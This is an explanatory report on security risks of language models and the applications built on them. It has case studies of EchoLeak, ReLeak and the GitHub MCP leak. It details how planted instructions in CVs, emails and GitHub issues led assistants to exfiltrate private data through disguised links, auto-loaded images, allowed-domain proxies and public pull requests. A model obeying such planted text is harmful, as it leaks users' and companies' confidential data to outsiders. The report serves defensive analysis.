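# Security risks of large language models and of the applications built on them

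## What a model is, what an application adds, and how the risk changes

A large language model (LLM) is a very large set of numbers, learned from text, that a computer uses to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are applications built on LLMs, and so are coding assistants, customer-service bots and programs that sort email. The security risks are the ways someone can exploit a model or application to harm its owners or users, for example by stealing data or triggering an action nobody authorised.

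Some of these risks come with the model into every application that uses it, while others come from the software around it. Many require both. For example, a model that obeys an instruction in a stranger's email does no damage until a program gives it the email and a way to act. The source of a risk determines who can fix the flaw, how many products share it, and whether a better model would help.

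### The weights and what they compute

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone may download. The smaller is a 12.8 GiB file that runs on a computer with as little as 16 GB of memory. The larger has 116.8 billion learned numbers, called weights, and takes up 60.8 GiB.

Running a model on text is called inference. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; these two models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Each token becomes a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers (36 in the larger model), where the computer multiplies and adds them using the weights, so that each token's list comes to reflect the tokens before it. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually one with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the computation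 for the next token. The weights do not change during this process, so someone who can only send text to a model can affect what it computes from that text but cannot alter the model itself.

This procedure does not open files or network connections. A model can write an email, including the address, but another program has to send it. Anthropic's guide for developers, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application tells the model which tools exist and what arguments each one takes. The model then outputs a structured request, which is still only text, naming a tool and filling in the arguments. Ordinary code reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same steps. When the loop runs for many rounds and the model chooses each next action, people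 call the application an agent. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's, but code still carries out the request.

A model's context is the text it receives for one response. An application assembles it from several sources, such as the developer's instructions, the user's question, documents and tool results, and combines them into one sequence of tokens. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank these sources when instructions conflict, with system messages at the top and tool output at the bottom, and special tokens mark which is which. But nothing in the computation enforces this learned ranking. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a developer can make it impossible for a database engine to treat a customer's entry as a command,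 whereas a model only predicts the next token and has no internal boundary between data and instructions.

Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested how much the markers affect a model's behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison summarised their work in June 2026 in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. The researchers added text in the style of a model's private reasoning to the end of forbidden requests. Models including gpt-oss-20b could treat this forged text as their own reasoning and comply. The style of the text affected the models more than the markers did. When the researchers reworded the forged text so that it kept its meaning but no longer sounded like reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

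### The application, one part at a time

In David C's example of an attack, the application does very little. A recruiter's program tells a model to score a CV against the job requirements, then supplies the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. At worst, the recruiter interviews the wrong person. Now suppose the recruiter's firm keeps adding features.

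The instruction to score CVs is already one part, the system prompt, which is text that the developer writes and the application places at the start of every context. Because it sits in the same sequence as everything else, an outsider can often get the model to repeat it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that how much this matters depends on what the developer wrote there. Leaking a password is much worse than leaking general guidance on behaviour. They advise developers to treat the prompt as configuration that others may recover.

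Next the firm adds retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, the application searches a store of documents, here every CV and interview note on file, and copies the best matches into the context. Anyone who can add a document to the store can therefore get text into the model's context, even when a recruiter is asking about somebody else. If the search does not check permissions, users may also receive passages from files they have no right to open. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that this second leak can happen even with a perfectly safe model.

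The firm can then add tools, also called connectors. Once it has connected a mailbox and a calendar, an attacker can use the hidden line in the CV to request actions in both, as well as an interview. David C measures the possible damage by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

How bad that would be depends on whose account the tools act under and which actions need somebody's approval. An assistant that works under the recruiter's account can read whatever the recruiter can, and a candidate who could never log in to the firm's mail may gain access to it through the assistant. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program uses its privileges on behalf of a party that lacks them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C argues that models are "inherently confusable" and wants ordinary code to limit the actions they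 can trigger. He cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the assistant could not open the firm's mail while reading CVs.

An application can leak data just by displaying the model's answer. If the display loads images, an answer can include the address of an image on an attacker's server with a salary figure added to the end, and the browser sends the figure to that server when it requests the image. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists image loading and clickable links among the channels for stealing data, so a developer who audits only the tools will miss some. Output can also return as input. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's Copilot for Word, in which hidden instructions in a source document led Copilot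 to copy those instructions into the new document, where they could affect anyone who later used it as a source.

Memory, finally, is text that the application saves from one session and inserts into later ones. A sentence planted by an attacker can stay there for weeks. Memory also puts private data into chats that have no documents attached. Ayush Paul demonstrated the risk in Claude's chat application, in a case that Willison reported in July 2026. Claude's tool for fetching web pages would open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice asking AI assistants to identify their user by following the letters. Claude followed the links to spell out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping the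 tool from following links on fetched pages.

Researchers have not settled on a name for a model and its application together. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, define an LLM system as a set of software components that put a model to use, with some combination of user interface, databases, and input and output processing. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's "large language model system" also includes monitoring and human operators, so a careless administrator is part of the system under their definition but not under the first. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, describe an agent as five separate parts: the model, the rule that builds its input, the tools, a gate that allows, blocks or holds for review each proposed tool call, and the environment of mailboxes, files and web pages. This last definition is the most useful for tracing an attack, because one can change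 a single part and hold the rest fixed. Laws and standards have their own definitions, and often use "system" to mean the model and application together.

"Base model" is even more confusing. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use it both for the model inside a larger system and for a model before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a task. A reader told that "the base model is vulnerable" cannot tell whether the weights are being contrasted with the application or with a later version of the weights. Using "model" for the weights and their computation, and "application" for the software around them, avoids this ambiguity.

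### Assets, flaws and scope

An asset is anything an attacker would want to read, change or disable. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) sorts the assets of an AI system into eight types, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters, and grades the attacker's power over each. For example, an attacker who can rewrite a tool's description controls that description completely but can only contribute to the model's input, because the description is one part of that input.

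A weakness is a type of error, such as failing to check who is asking for a document. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product. Two public catalogues list them separately, CWE for weaknesses and CVE for vulnerabilities. Writers on LLMs use the terms less strictly; Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a kind of weakness. Flaws in models and flaws in ordinary software can interact. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a conventional code-injection bug that lets an attacker alter a model's input, which then makes it possible to manipulate the model.

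The scope of a risk covers what a flaw can damage, in which deployments it is present, and who is able to repair it. Paul's attack exposed what Claude remembered about a user. It worked only where memory and the page-fetching tool came together, and Anthropic could repair it by changing the tool. A flaw in the gpt-oss weights would have a very different scope. It would be present in every downloaded copy, and OpenAI acknowledges that after release it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. For the same reason the company calls its document a model card and not a system card: other people will build the systems, and some of them will have to recreate protections that OpenAI's own products already include. (The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, CVSS, a standard for rating severity, has a metric that is also called Scope. It is narrower. As Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based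 Systems Break?*, explain, it records whether a vulnerability under one security authority can affect another.)

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is input from the user that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, so the user is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in content that an application feeds to its model, as the candidate did with the CV, and the application's user is usually the victim.

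Willison drew the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection. He coined "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, an attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as a command. By March 2024, Willison (2024) was complaining that people used the term for jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his definitions from that time. Jailbreaking tries to defeat safety filters built into the model. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to a prompt written by its developer. If trusted and untrusted text are not joined, the attack is not prompt injection. The definition includes attacks by users who type hostile text into such an application, while "indirect" prompt injection covers only attacks by third parties.

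Moia and colleagues observe that the literature still often uses "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate the terms but allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how its writer changed their mind about the distinction after a discussion on X that involved Willison, Riley Goodside and Kai Greshake.

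Treating jailbreaking and prompt injection as one problem makes some sense for people who work on a model's weights. In an experiment by Ye and his co-authors, forged reasoning defeated safety training, which makes it a jailbreak. It exploited the model's confusion over who is speaking, and the same confusion leads models to obey instructions planted in a CV. But treating the two as one is harmful for people who build applications. Willison finds that developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking tend to dismiss it, because a chatbot that recites a napalm recipe embarrasses its vendor and not them. They are then unprepared for prompt injection attacks that reach their own customers' data.

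### The chance that one attempt succeeds

A simple formula shows where the model enters and where the application does:

p = r × f × e

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The first factor, r, is the chance that the hostile text reaches the context; f is the chance that the model follows it; and e is the chance that the resulting action passes the application's checks. If a success costs L, the expected loss from one attempt is p × L. The value of r depends on what the application fetches, and e on its tools, permissions and display. Only f is mainly a property of the model. (In a jailbreak r is 1, because the attacker is the one typing.)

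The numbers in this example are invented. Attackers send the recruitment firm CVs with a hidden request to forward its salary records. Half of these CVs reach the model's context (r = 0.5), the model follows the request 5% of the time (f = 0.05), and the application lets through 40% of the resulting emails (e = 0.4). Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability p = 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 1%. If a successful attack costs the firm $200,000, the average loss per attempt is $2,000. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

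| Invented case | p | At least one success in 100 attempts | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 63% | $2,000 |
| Better model, f = 0.025 | 0.5% | 39% | $1,000 |
| Stricter checks, e = 0.01 | 0.025% | 2.5% | $50 |
| No outward channel, e = 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Halving e has the same effect as halving f, but the two differ in how far they can be reduced. A few lines of code that restrict outgoing mail to addresses in the firm's own directory can cut e by a large factor, and removing the mail tool can bring it to zero. Nobody can guarantee comparable reductions in f.

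The last row of the table shows the same model in a summariser, an application that reads CVs and displays a summary in a window that loads no images and offers no links. It cannot send the salary records anywhere, but it can still mislead its reader. The "action" for that harm is displaying a false summary, and there may be no check to stop it, so e could be close to 1. Each harm therefore needs its own e and L. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison reported on in 2026, similarly limits the outbound requests that could carry data away, but OpenAI acknowledges that planted text may still distort an answer.

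Willison's "lethal trifecta" also fits the formula. He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Without private data there is nothing to lose, so L is zero. Without untrusted content r is zero, and without outside communication e is zero. None of the three items corresponds to f, because he assumes that the model will sometimes obey instructions in the untrusted content.

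Real attempts also pass through a series of stages. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) uses data released by Microsoft to analyse submissions to LLMail-Inject, a challenge in which contestants attacked an email assistant. The first phase had 370,724 submissions, and the assistant retrieved 97.7% of them. About half of the retrieved messages got past the defences, about 22% of those led to a tool call, and about 7% of the tool calls had both the destination and the content that the attacker wanted. These stages do not match r, f and e exactly, because the defences come before the tool call. In all, 0.814% of submissions succeeded completely, which is still about 3,000 successful attacks.

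Zhao and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the model from that of the application. They ran OpenClaw, an open agent program, on a virtual machine with test accounts for mail and chat, and tried 169 attacks with each of five models. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, nearly a threefold difference between models. With one of the five, GPT-5.3-Codex, they then added a filter on incoming text and a gate on tool calls. No tested attack reached its goal, and in a separate set of harmless tasks the defence interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls. They warn that they tailored the defence to these tests. Still, changing the model alone never brought the success rate below 10.7%.

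### Where the formula misleads

The 100 attempts in the example were independent, but real attackers learn from each failure. David C expects them to need several tries to refine an attack, and therefore advises defenders to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. Hashmi and colleagues measured how quickly past data can become outdated. They trained a classifier to predict which submissions would lead to a tool call and measured its F1 score, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.527 when tested on a random sample of the data, but only 0.077 when trained on the first phase of the challenge and tested on the second.

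A run of failed attacks can mislead in the same way. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code, its coding agent, in "auto mode", where a classifier allows or denies the agent's actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the versions current in July 2026. If those attempts were independent draws from all future attacks, one could say with 95% confidence that the true success rate was below about 0.4%. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger produced an attack that he says works 80% of the time. He led Claude Code to unpack an archive and run harmless-looking code, which silently loaded a malicious file from the archive. Willison, who reported both results, later agreed with a reader that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. The 720 failures may therefore give a good estimate of f, but Rehberger's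 attack did not depend on f.

The other difficulty is that the three factors depend on one another. The product is exact if f is measured only on text that reached the context, and e only on actions that the model then attempted. Teams seldom do this. They test the model and the checks separately and multiply the averages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the attackers are clumsy and never succeed at either step, while the model follows the other half 10% of the time and the checks pass 80% of their actions. Separate tests over both groups would give f = 0.05 and e = 0.4, as before, and with r = 0.5 the formula would again give 1%. The true figure is 2%, because the attempts that can sway the model are also the ones likely to pass the checks. Over 100 attempts drawn at random from both groups, the chance of at least one success is then 87%, not 63%.

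Nagaraja and Bahsi account for this kind of dependence when they score attacks on a hospital assistant. They divide an attack into preconditions, such as a stolen login, and execution, such as the injected prompt. If most ways of meeting the preconditions are difficult, they rate the execution as difficult too, reasoning that an attacker with a fragile foothold has fewer options. They give the whole path the score of its hardest step rather than multiplying the steps' scores, because CVSS exploitability scores are ratings, not probabilities. A defence that makes some other step harder may therefore leave the path's score unchanged.

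## Data theft through an email assistant: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that they could steal a company's internal data by sending one of its employees an email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Aim Labs called the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix, made on Microsoft's servers, to May. On 11 June Microsoft published an advisory for the flaw (CVE-2025-32711), and Aim Labs described the attack publicly.

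### What the attacker could do

Copilot answers questions by retrieving information from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. In early 2025 it used OpenAI's GPT-4 (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

The attacker is an outsider with no account at the company who cannot log in to Copilot and can only send an email. The email contains only text, so a malware scanner finds nothing. The victim is an employee who occasionally asks Copilot for help with ordinary work, and Copilot can read whatever that employee can read.

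Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click", but it works only if the employee asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on many subjects that office workers ask about. Search systems often cut long texts into pieces and compare each piece with the question, so such an email has many chances to match. The researchers did not know how Copilot's own search worked, but in their demonstration it retrieved the email for questions on various topics. The long email was an easy way to raise r in the formula p = r × f × e.

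The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and the internal files Copilot had just fetched. Ravia adds that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting would have prevented it.

### The chain from the inbox to the attacker's server

Microsoft had put several defences in the way, and the attack had to get past each of them.

The email first had to pass a classifier, a separate program that Microsoft had trained to recognise planted instructions and keep them away from the model. Aim Labs worded its instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Office workers often send each other instructions, so the email looked normal. Ravia also blames the classifier's failure on a shortage of realistic attacks for training such programs.

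When the employee asked a relevant question, Copilot retrieved the email and put it in the same context as the company's internal documents. The model then followed the email's instructions to pick out confidential information from the rest of the context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. As instructed, it did not mention the email, so the employee could not see where the strange part of the answer had come from.

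Microsoft's software removed links to outside websites before displaying Copilot's answers. But Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text that allows several ways of writing a link, and the software recognised only the most common one. A link written another way stayed in the answer, and an employee who clicked on it would have sent the data in its address to the attacker.

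Aim Labs then removed the need for a click by having the model write the address as the source of an image, which the browser would request automatically. The link remover missed this form too.

The last obstacle was the content security policy of Copilot's web page, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch any address a visitor supplied. SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, would do this only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Teams had no such condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen text.

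| Step | Component that failed | Would a different model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The email passes the injection check | Microsoft's classifier | No, the classifier is separate from the model that answers |
| Outside and internal text enter one context | Copilot's retrieval | No, the application chooses what to combine |
| The planted instructions take effect | GPT-4 | Yes, if it had ignored them |
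| The outside address stays in the answer | Link remover | No |
| The browser requests the image unprompted | Copilot's chat page | No |
| The request reaches the attacker | List of allowed domains, and the Teams service | No |

The attack would have failed if the model had not followed the instructions in the email. It would also have failed if the link remover had recognised every form of link. That fix would have worked for any email and any model, and it is far easier to test, because a programmer can list all the ways of writing a link in Markdown but not all the ways of wording a request.

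A more capable model would not necessarily have been safer. Ravia considers GPT-4's ability to follow complex instructions crucial to the attack, and a weaker model might have failed to assemble the address.

### The term "LLM scope violation"

Ravia classifies EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection but proposes a narrower term, "LLM scope violation", for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. (This "scope" is unrelated to the CVSS metric.) He compares the term to "stack overflow", the name for one kind of buffer overflow, a common memory error. Once engineers had a name for that kind, they could build a specific defence against it, and he hopes the new term will help in the same way.

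Defenders could use the definition to look for emails from outside that refer to data beyond themselves. But it wrongly attributes the violation to GPT-4, which had no boundary to violate because Copilot had already mixed the stranger's email with the company's files. The definition also relies heavily on the word "consent", because employees often want outside and internal text combined, for example to check a supplier's quote against a contract.

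Aim Security also had a commercial interest in presenting the attack as new, and Ravia's article ends by recommending the company's product against scope violations. Willison's note on the article, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of data thefts already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs' contribution was to show that such a theft could work in a major office product without a click.

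### Severity, exploitation and repair

Microsoft rated the vulnerability "critical", with a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it "high", with a score of 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). Both judged that an attacker could exploit it over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the victim. Microsoft also judged that the flaw in Copilot damages something under a different security authority and that an attacker could alter some data. The NVD judged neither to be true. By the CVSS formula, the change of authority alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, so more than half of the gap depends on whether Copilot and the files it reads fall under the same security authority. The limited power to alter data accounts for the rest.

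Nobody has reported an attack on a customer. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after disclosure. The lack of reports from customers is weak evidence, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence, because the data would have passed through servers that Microsoft runs.

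Much less is known about the repair. Microsoft applied it centrally, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE record does not describe what changed or give version numbers that would let an outsider compare Copilot before and after. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft "reportedly" added options to restrict outside communications in some contexts, and that Copilot now strips certain links and images from content that comes from outside. If that is right, Microsoft made it harder for malicious content to get in and for data to get out, but this would not show that the model had become better at ignoring a stranger's instructions.

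The CVE record lists the affected product as Microsoft 365 Copilot, but TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft had fixed the problem in its generative AI "model". An assistant that another company had built on GPT-4 would not have had the loophole in Teams or received Microsoft's repair, though it might still combine strangers' emails with private files. TechRadar's wording could lead that company to think that its assistant had been at risk and was now safe.

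### Why a model is an "inherently confusable deputy"

The post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre appeared in December 2025, six months after EchoLeak was disclosed. It is mainly a warning to engineers who know SQL injection and expect prompt injection to have a similar fix.

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with an empty slot and supply the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed, so the database can treat the text only as a value for the slot. A prompt has no such slots. Developers can mark some text as data, or train a model to give it less weight, but David C describes these measures as imposing a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not have one.

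His own comparison, with the confused deputy, fits EchoLeak well. Copilot had the right to read the company's files, and the attacker, who did not, got Copilot to use that right on their behalf. In ordinary software, an engineer can fix a confused deputy by checking on whose behalf the program makes each request. This is much harder with a model, because its output carries no record of whose words caused it. Copilot's software could detect a web address in an answer, but not whether the employee or the attacker had wanted it there.

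David C suggests that organisations should limit what a confused model can do and ask whether they can tolerate the remaining risk. If they cannot, the task may not suit an LLM. He fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches to establish better habits.

He wrote that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and he recommends marking outside text as one way to make attacks harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* overstates his position when it reports him as arguing that detection, training and marking are "doomed to failure". He does reject filters that search for known hostile phrases, because an attacker can always reword them. The EchoLeak email, for example, was worded like office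 mail.

Limiting the harm also makes Copilot less useful. Under the rule David C favours, a model reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's privileges. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop Copilot from checking the supplier's quote against the contract. Reddy and Gujral propose a "hard separation" between outside and internal text, and accept that Copilot might then overlook relevant information. A hard separation would keep the two kinds of text out of the same context. One of their methods instead wraps outside text in tags and instructs the model not to obey anything inside them, which is a soft separation because it works only as long as the model follows that instruction.

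### Could better training remove the problem?

David C's argument shows that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour without a built-in boundary, but not that the model will often misbehave. Someone could still argue that training will keep lowering the failure rate until it no longer matters.

A low failure rate might be enough for accidents, but an attacker can try again. Suppose a future model obeyed only one planted instruction in 1,000. If an attacker sent 5,000 emails, and each was an independent attempt that reached the model and met no other defence, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Attackers who refined their wording between attempts would have an even higher chance.

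Attacks like EchoLeak are also difficult to prevent because a request to gather confidential project files is legitimate from a manager and hostile from a stranger, even if the words are identical. Training cannot teach a model to tell the two apart from the wording alone. The application has to supply reliable information about the sender, and training can then teach the model to use it. A model that ignored all instructions in emails would be safer, but it could not help an employee who wanted to act on the manager's request.

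Better training is therefore worthwhile because it lowers f in every application that uses the model, but how much it helps depends on what the application lets the model read and do. Matsuoka (2026) reaches a similar view in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which studies hidden backdoors in agents. A slightly susceptible model with too many privileges can do substantial harm, even though a malicious model without authority may do nothing.

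### Copilot flaws after EchoLeak

On 3 December 2026 the team that found EchoLeak, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, showed that an outsider's email could still direct Copilot, which suggests that Microsoft's repair had not fixed the underlying cause. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three new zero-click attacks. Each starts as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieves when an employee asks an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences against injected instructions blocked none of them.

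The attacks differ in how the data gets out:

- **Images.** Copilot put confidential text into the address of an image. The browser requested the image through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which passed the data to an outside server. This closely resembles the route through Teams.
- **Generated files.** Copilot created an Office or PDF document containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the file in the background. In tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*.
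- **Code.** Copilot can run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation guarantees has no network access. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data out directly. This flaw scored 8.6 on the CVSS scale, after an initial 7.4.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the route through code on 17 September, the one through files on 11 November and the one through images on 15 November. It again made the fixes on its own servers. Cato knew of no affected customers.

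Other researchers had found related problems earlier in 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), published in June by the security company Varonis, describes an attack that combined prompt injection with two classic web bugs. It needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address and also sent data out through Bing. Two months later Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which used malicious links and planted text in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The same month, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed how a malicious document could give an attacker a live channel into an employee's Copilot session. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a Copilot disclosure flaw from October 2025 with the same 9.3 score as EchoLeak, but it may not belong with these attacks, because it is unclear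 from the description whether planted text was involved.

The attackers' way in was the same as in January 2025, which is strong evidence that the EchoLeak repair had not removed the underlying weakness. More features and more people looking may explain part of this run of discoveries. Copilot had gained new abilities since EchoLeak, but these explain only the new ways of getting data out. The ReLeak team also used AI agents that studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, so progress in AI now helps attackers as well as defenders.

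ReLeak supports David C's prediction, although it does not prove that training can never succeed. It also exposes a weakness in his advice, because limits written in ordinary code protect data only if they cover every route by which data can leave. Microsoft had missed three, including one in a sandbox it had promised was sealed.

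## Private code leaked through a connector: the GitHub case of 2025

Microsoft assembled Copilot and ran it on its own servers, so the company could fix EchoLeak without its customers' help. Many people now assemble their own assistants by connecting one company's model to other companies' tools. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security company Invariant Labs showed that such an assistant could publish its user's private files after reading a stranger's message on GitHub. They found no bug in the code of the connector that linked the assistant to GitHub, and it was unclear who should prevent the leak.

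### What the connector does and what the token permits

GitHub stores programmers' code in repositories. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people the owner has admitted can read a private one. Strangers can usually file an "issue" (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and they can read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to its files.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools in that format. GitHub publishes an open-source MCP server. When a user connects it to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, the server supplies a list of tools, such as tools for reading a repository's issues or opening a pull request. Claude Desktop passes the model's tool requests to the server, which carries them out on GitHub.

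The user also gives the server an access token, a secret string that GitHub links to the user's account and to a set of permissions. GitHub accepts any request that carries the token and falls within those permissions, regardless of who prompted it. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent works through the user's account. The agent is therefore another confused deputy. A token can cover a single repository or everything the account can open. GitHub leaves that choice to users, advising them to enable whatever permissions they "feel comfortable granting" to their AI tools.

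### The Pacman repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack on a demonstration account. The account had a public repository containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones containing personal projects and information about the user. The researchers filed an issue on the game, and Willison reproduces the issue's text in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They complained that the game's author was not widely recognised, so they asked for a chapter about the author in the README, the file that introduces a repository. The chapter was to draw on the README files of all the author's repositories and list everything else the author was working on. They added that the author "does not care about privacy!"

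The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read them until it reached the planted one, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request on the game's public repository. Anyone could now read the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

The researchers attacked their own account and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. Still, they made little effort to disguise the request.

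### Why no component's test would have found the leak

The connector returned the right file and opened the right pull request, so a test of those functions would have passed. A test of whether GitHub refuses requests outside the token's permissions would also have passed, because the user was entitled to read the private repositories and write to the public one. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP with no obvious fix* concludes that everything was "working as designed".

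That is a generous description of the model, since a sensible human assistant would not publish an employer's salary on a stranger's assurance. But the model had some reason to act on the issue, because issues are requests for work and people connect agents to GitHub partly to carry them out. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a Hacker News user who made this point about a later attack, arguing that prompt injection differs from SQL injection because people intend the input as an instruction.

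Testing the model alone could show that it follows planted requests, but not the consequences, which depend on what the model can access. If its token had covered only the Pacman repository, the same mistake would have produced a harmless paragraph about the author. Matsuoka argues more generally that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside different software.

Each tool call was also acceptable by itself. Users often want an agent to read a private file or open a public pull request. The harm came from putting the private file's contents in the public pull request, a sequence that Invariant Labs calls a "toxic agent flow". To find this flaw, a tester would need this token, these repositories and a stranger's issue together, and usually only the person who set up the assistant has all of them.

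Invariant Labs announced a "critical vulnerability" affecting GitHub's MCP server, but explained further down the same post that the server's code had no flaw. The announcement could have led a reader to wait for a new version of the server or switch to another connector with the same access, and neither would have helped.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out can also be used to check a combination of tools without testing every attack. The check has to cover all the tools available in a session. Willison had worried that users would combine several MCP servers that each supplied one condition, and then found that GitHub's server supplied all three.

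Applying the check to variations on the Pacman case shows what each change would achieve:

| Set-up | Private data | Attacker's text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | All private repositories | Any stranger's issue | Public pull request |
| Token for the game only | None | Any stranger's issue | Public pull request |
| Issues from trusted contributors only | All private repositories | Only if a contributor is malicious or has lost control of an account | Public pull request |
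| Token that can read but not write | All private repositories | Any stranger's issue | None through the token, though another part of the application may publish the answer |

The check shows whether data theft is possible but not how likely it is, and many useful coding assistants meet all three conditions. It also covers only theft, so it misses attacks such as a planted instruction to delete files, which can work even if the assistant can't read private data or send data out.

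Microsoft (2026) uses a stricter rule for automated AI jobs on GitHub. It treats a job that reads untrusted content as high-risk if the job also has secrets, tools for reading files, or a channel to the outside. Microsoft began this work after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories. In one, the attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment in an issue. A maintainer reading the issue on GitHub's website would not have seen the comment, but a model would have received it.

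### What each party could change, and at what cost

The user could have prevented the Pacman leak with a token limited to that one repository. This remedy does not depend on the model. It is less convenient, because the user needs different tokens for different jobs and cannot ask the agent to reuse code from a private project. Invariant Labs objects that tokens are often too rigid for agents. Since January, GitHub's server has offered the model only the tools that the token's permissions allow (GitHub, 2026), but this does not reduce what a broad token can access.

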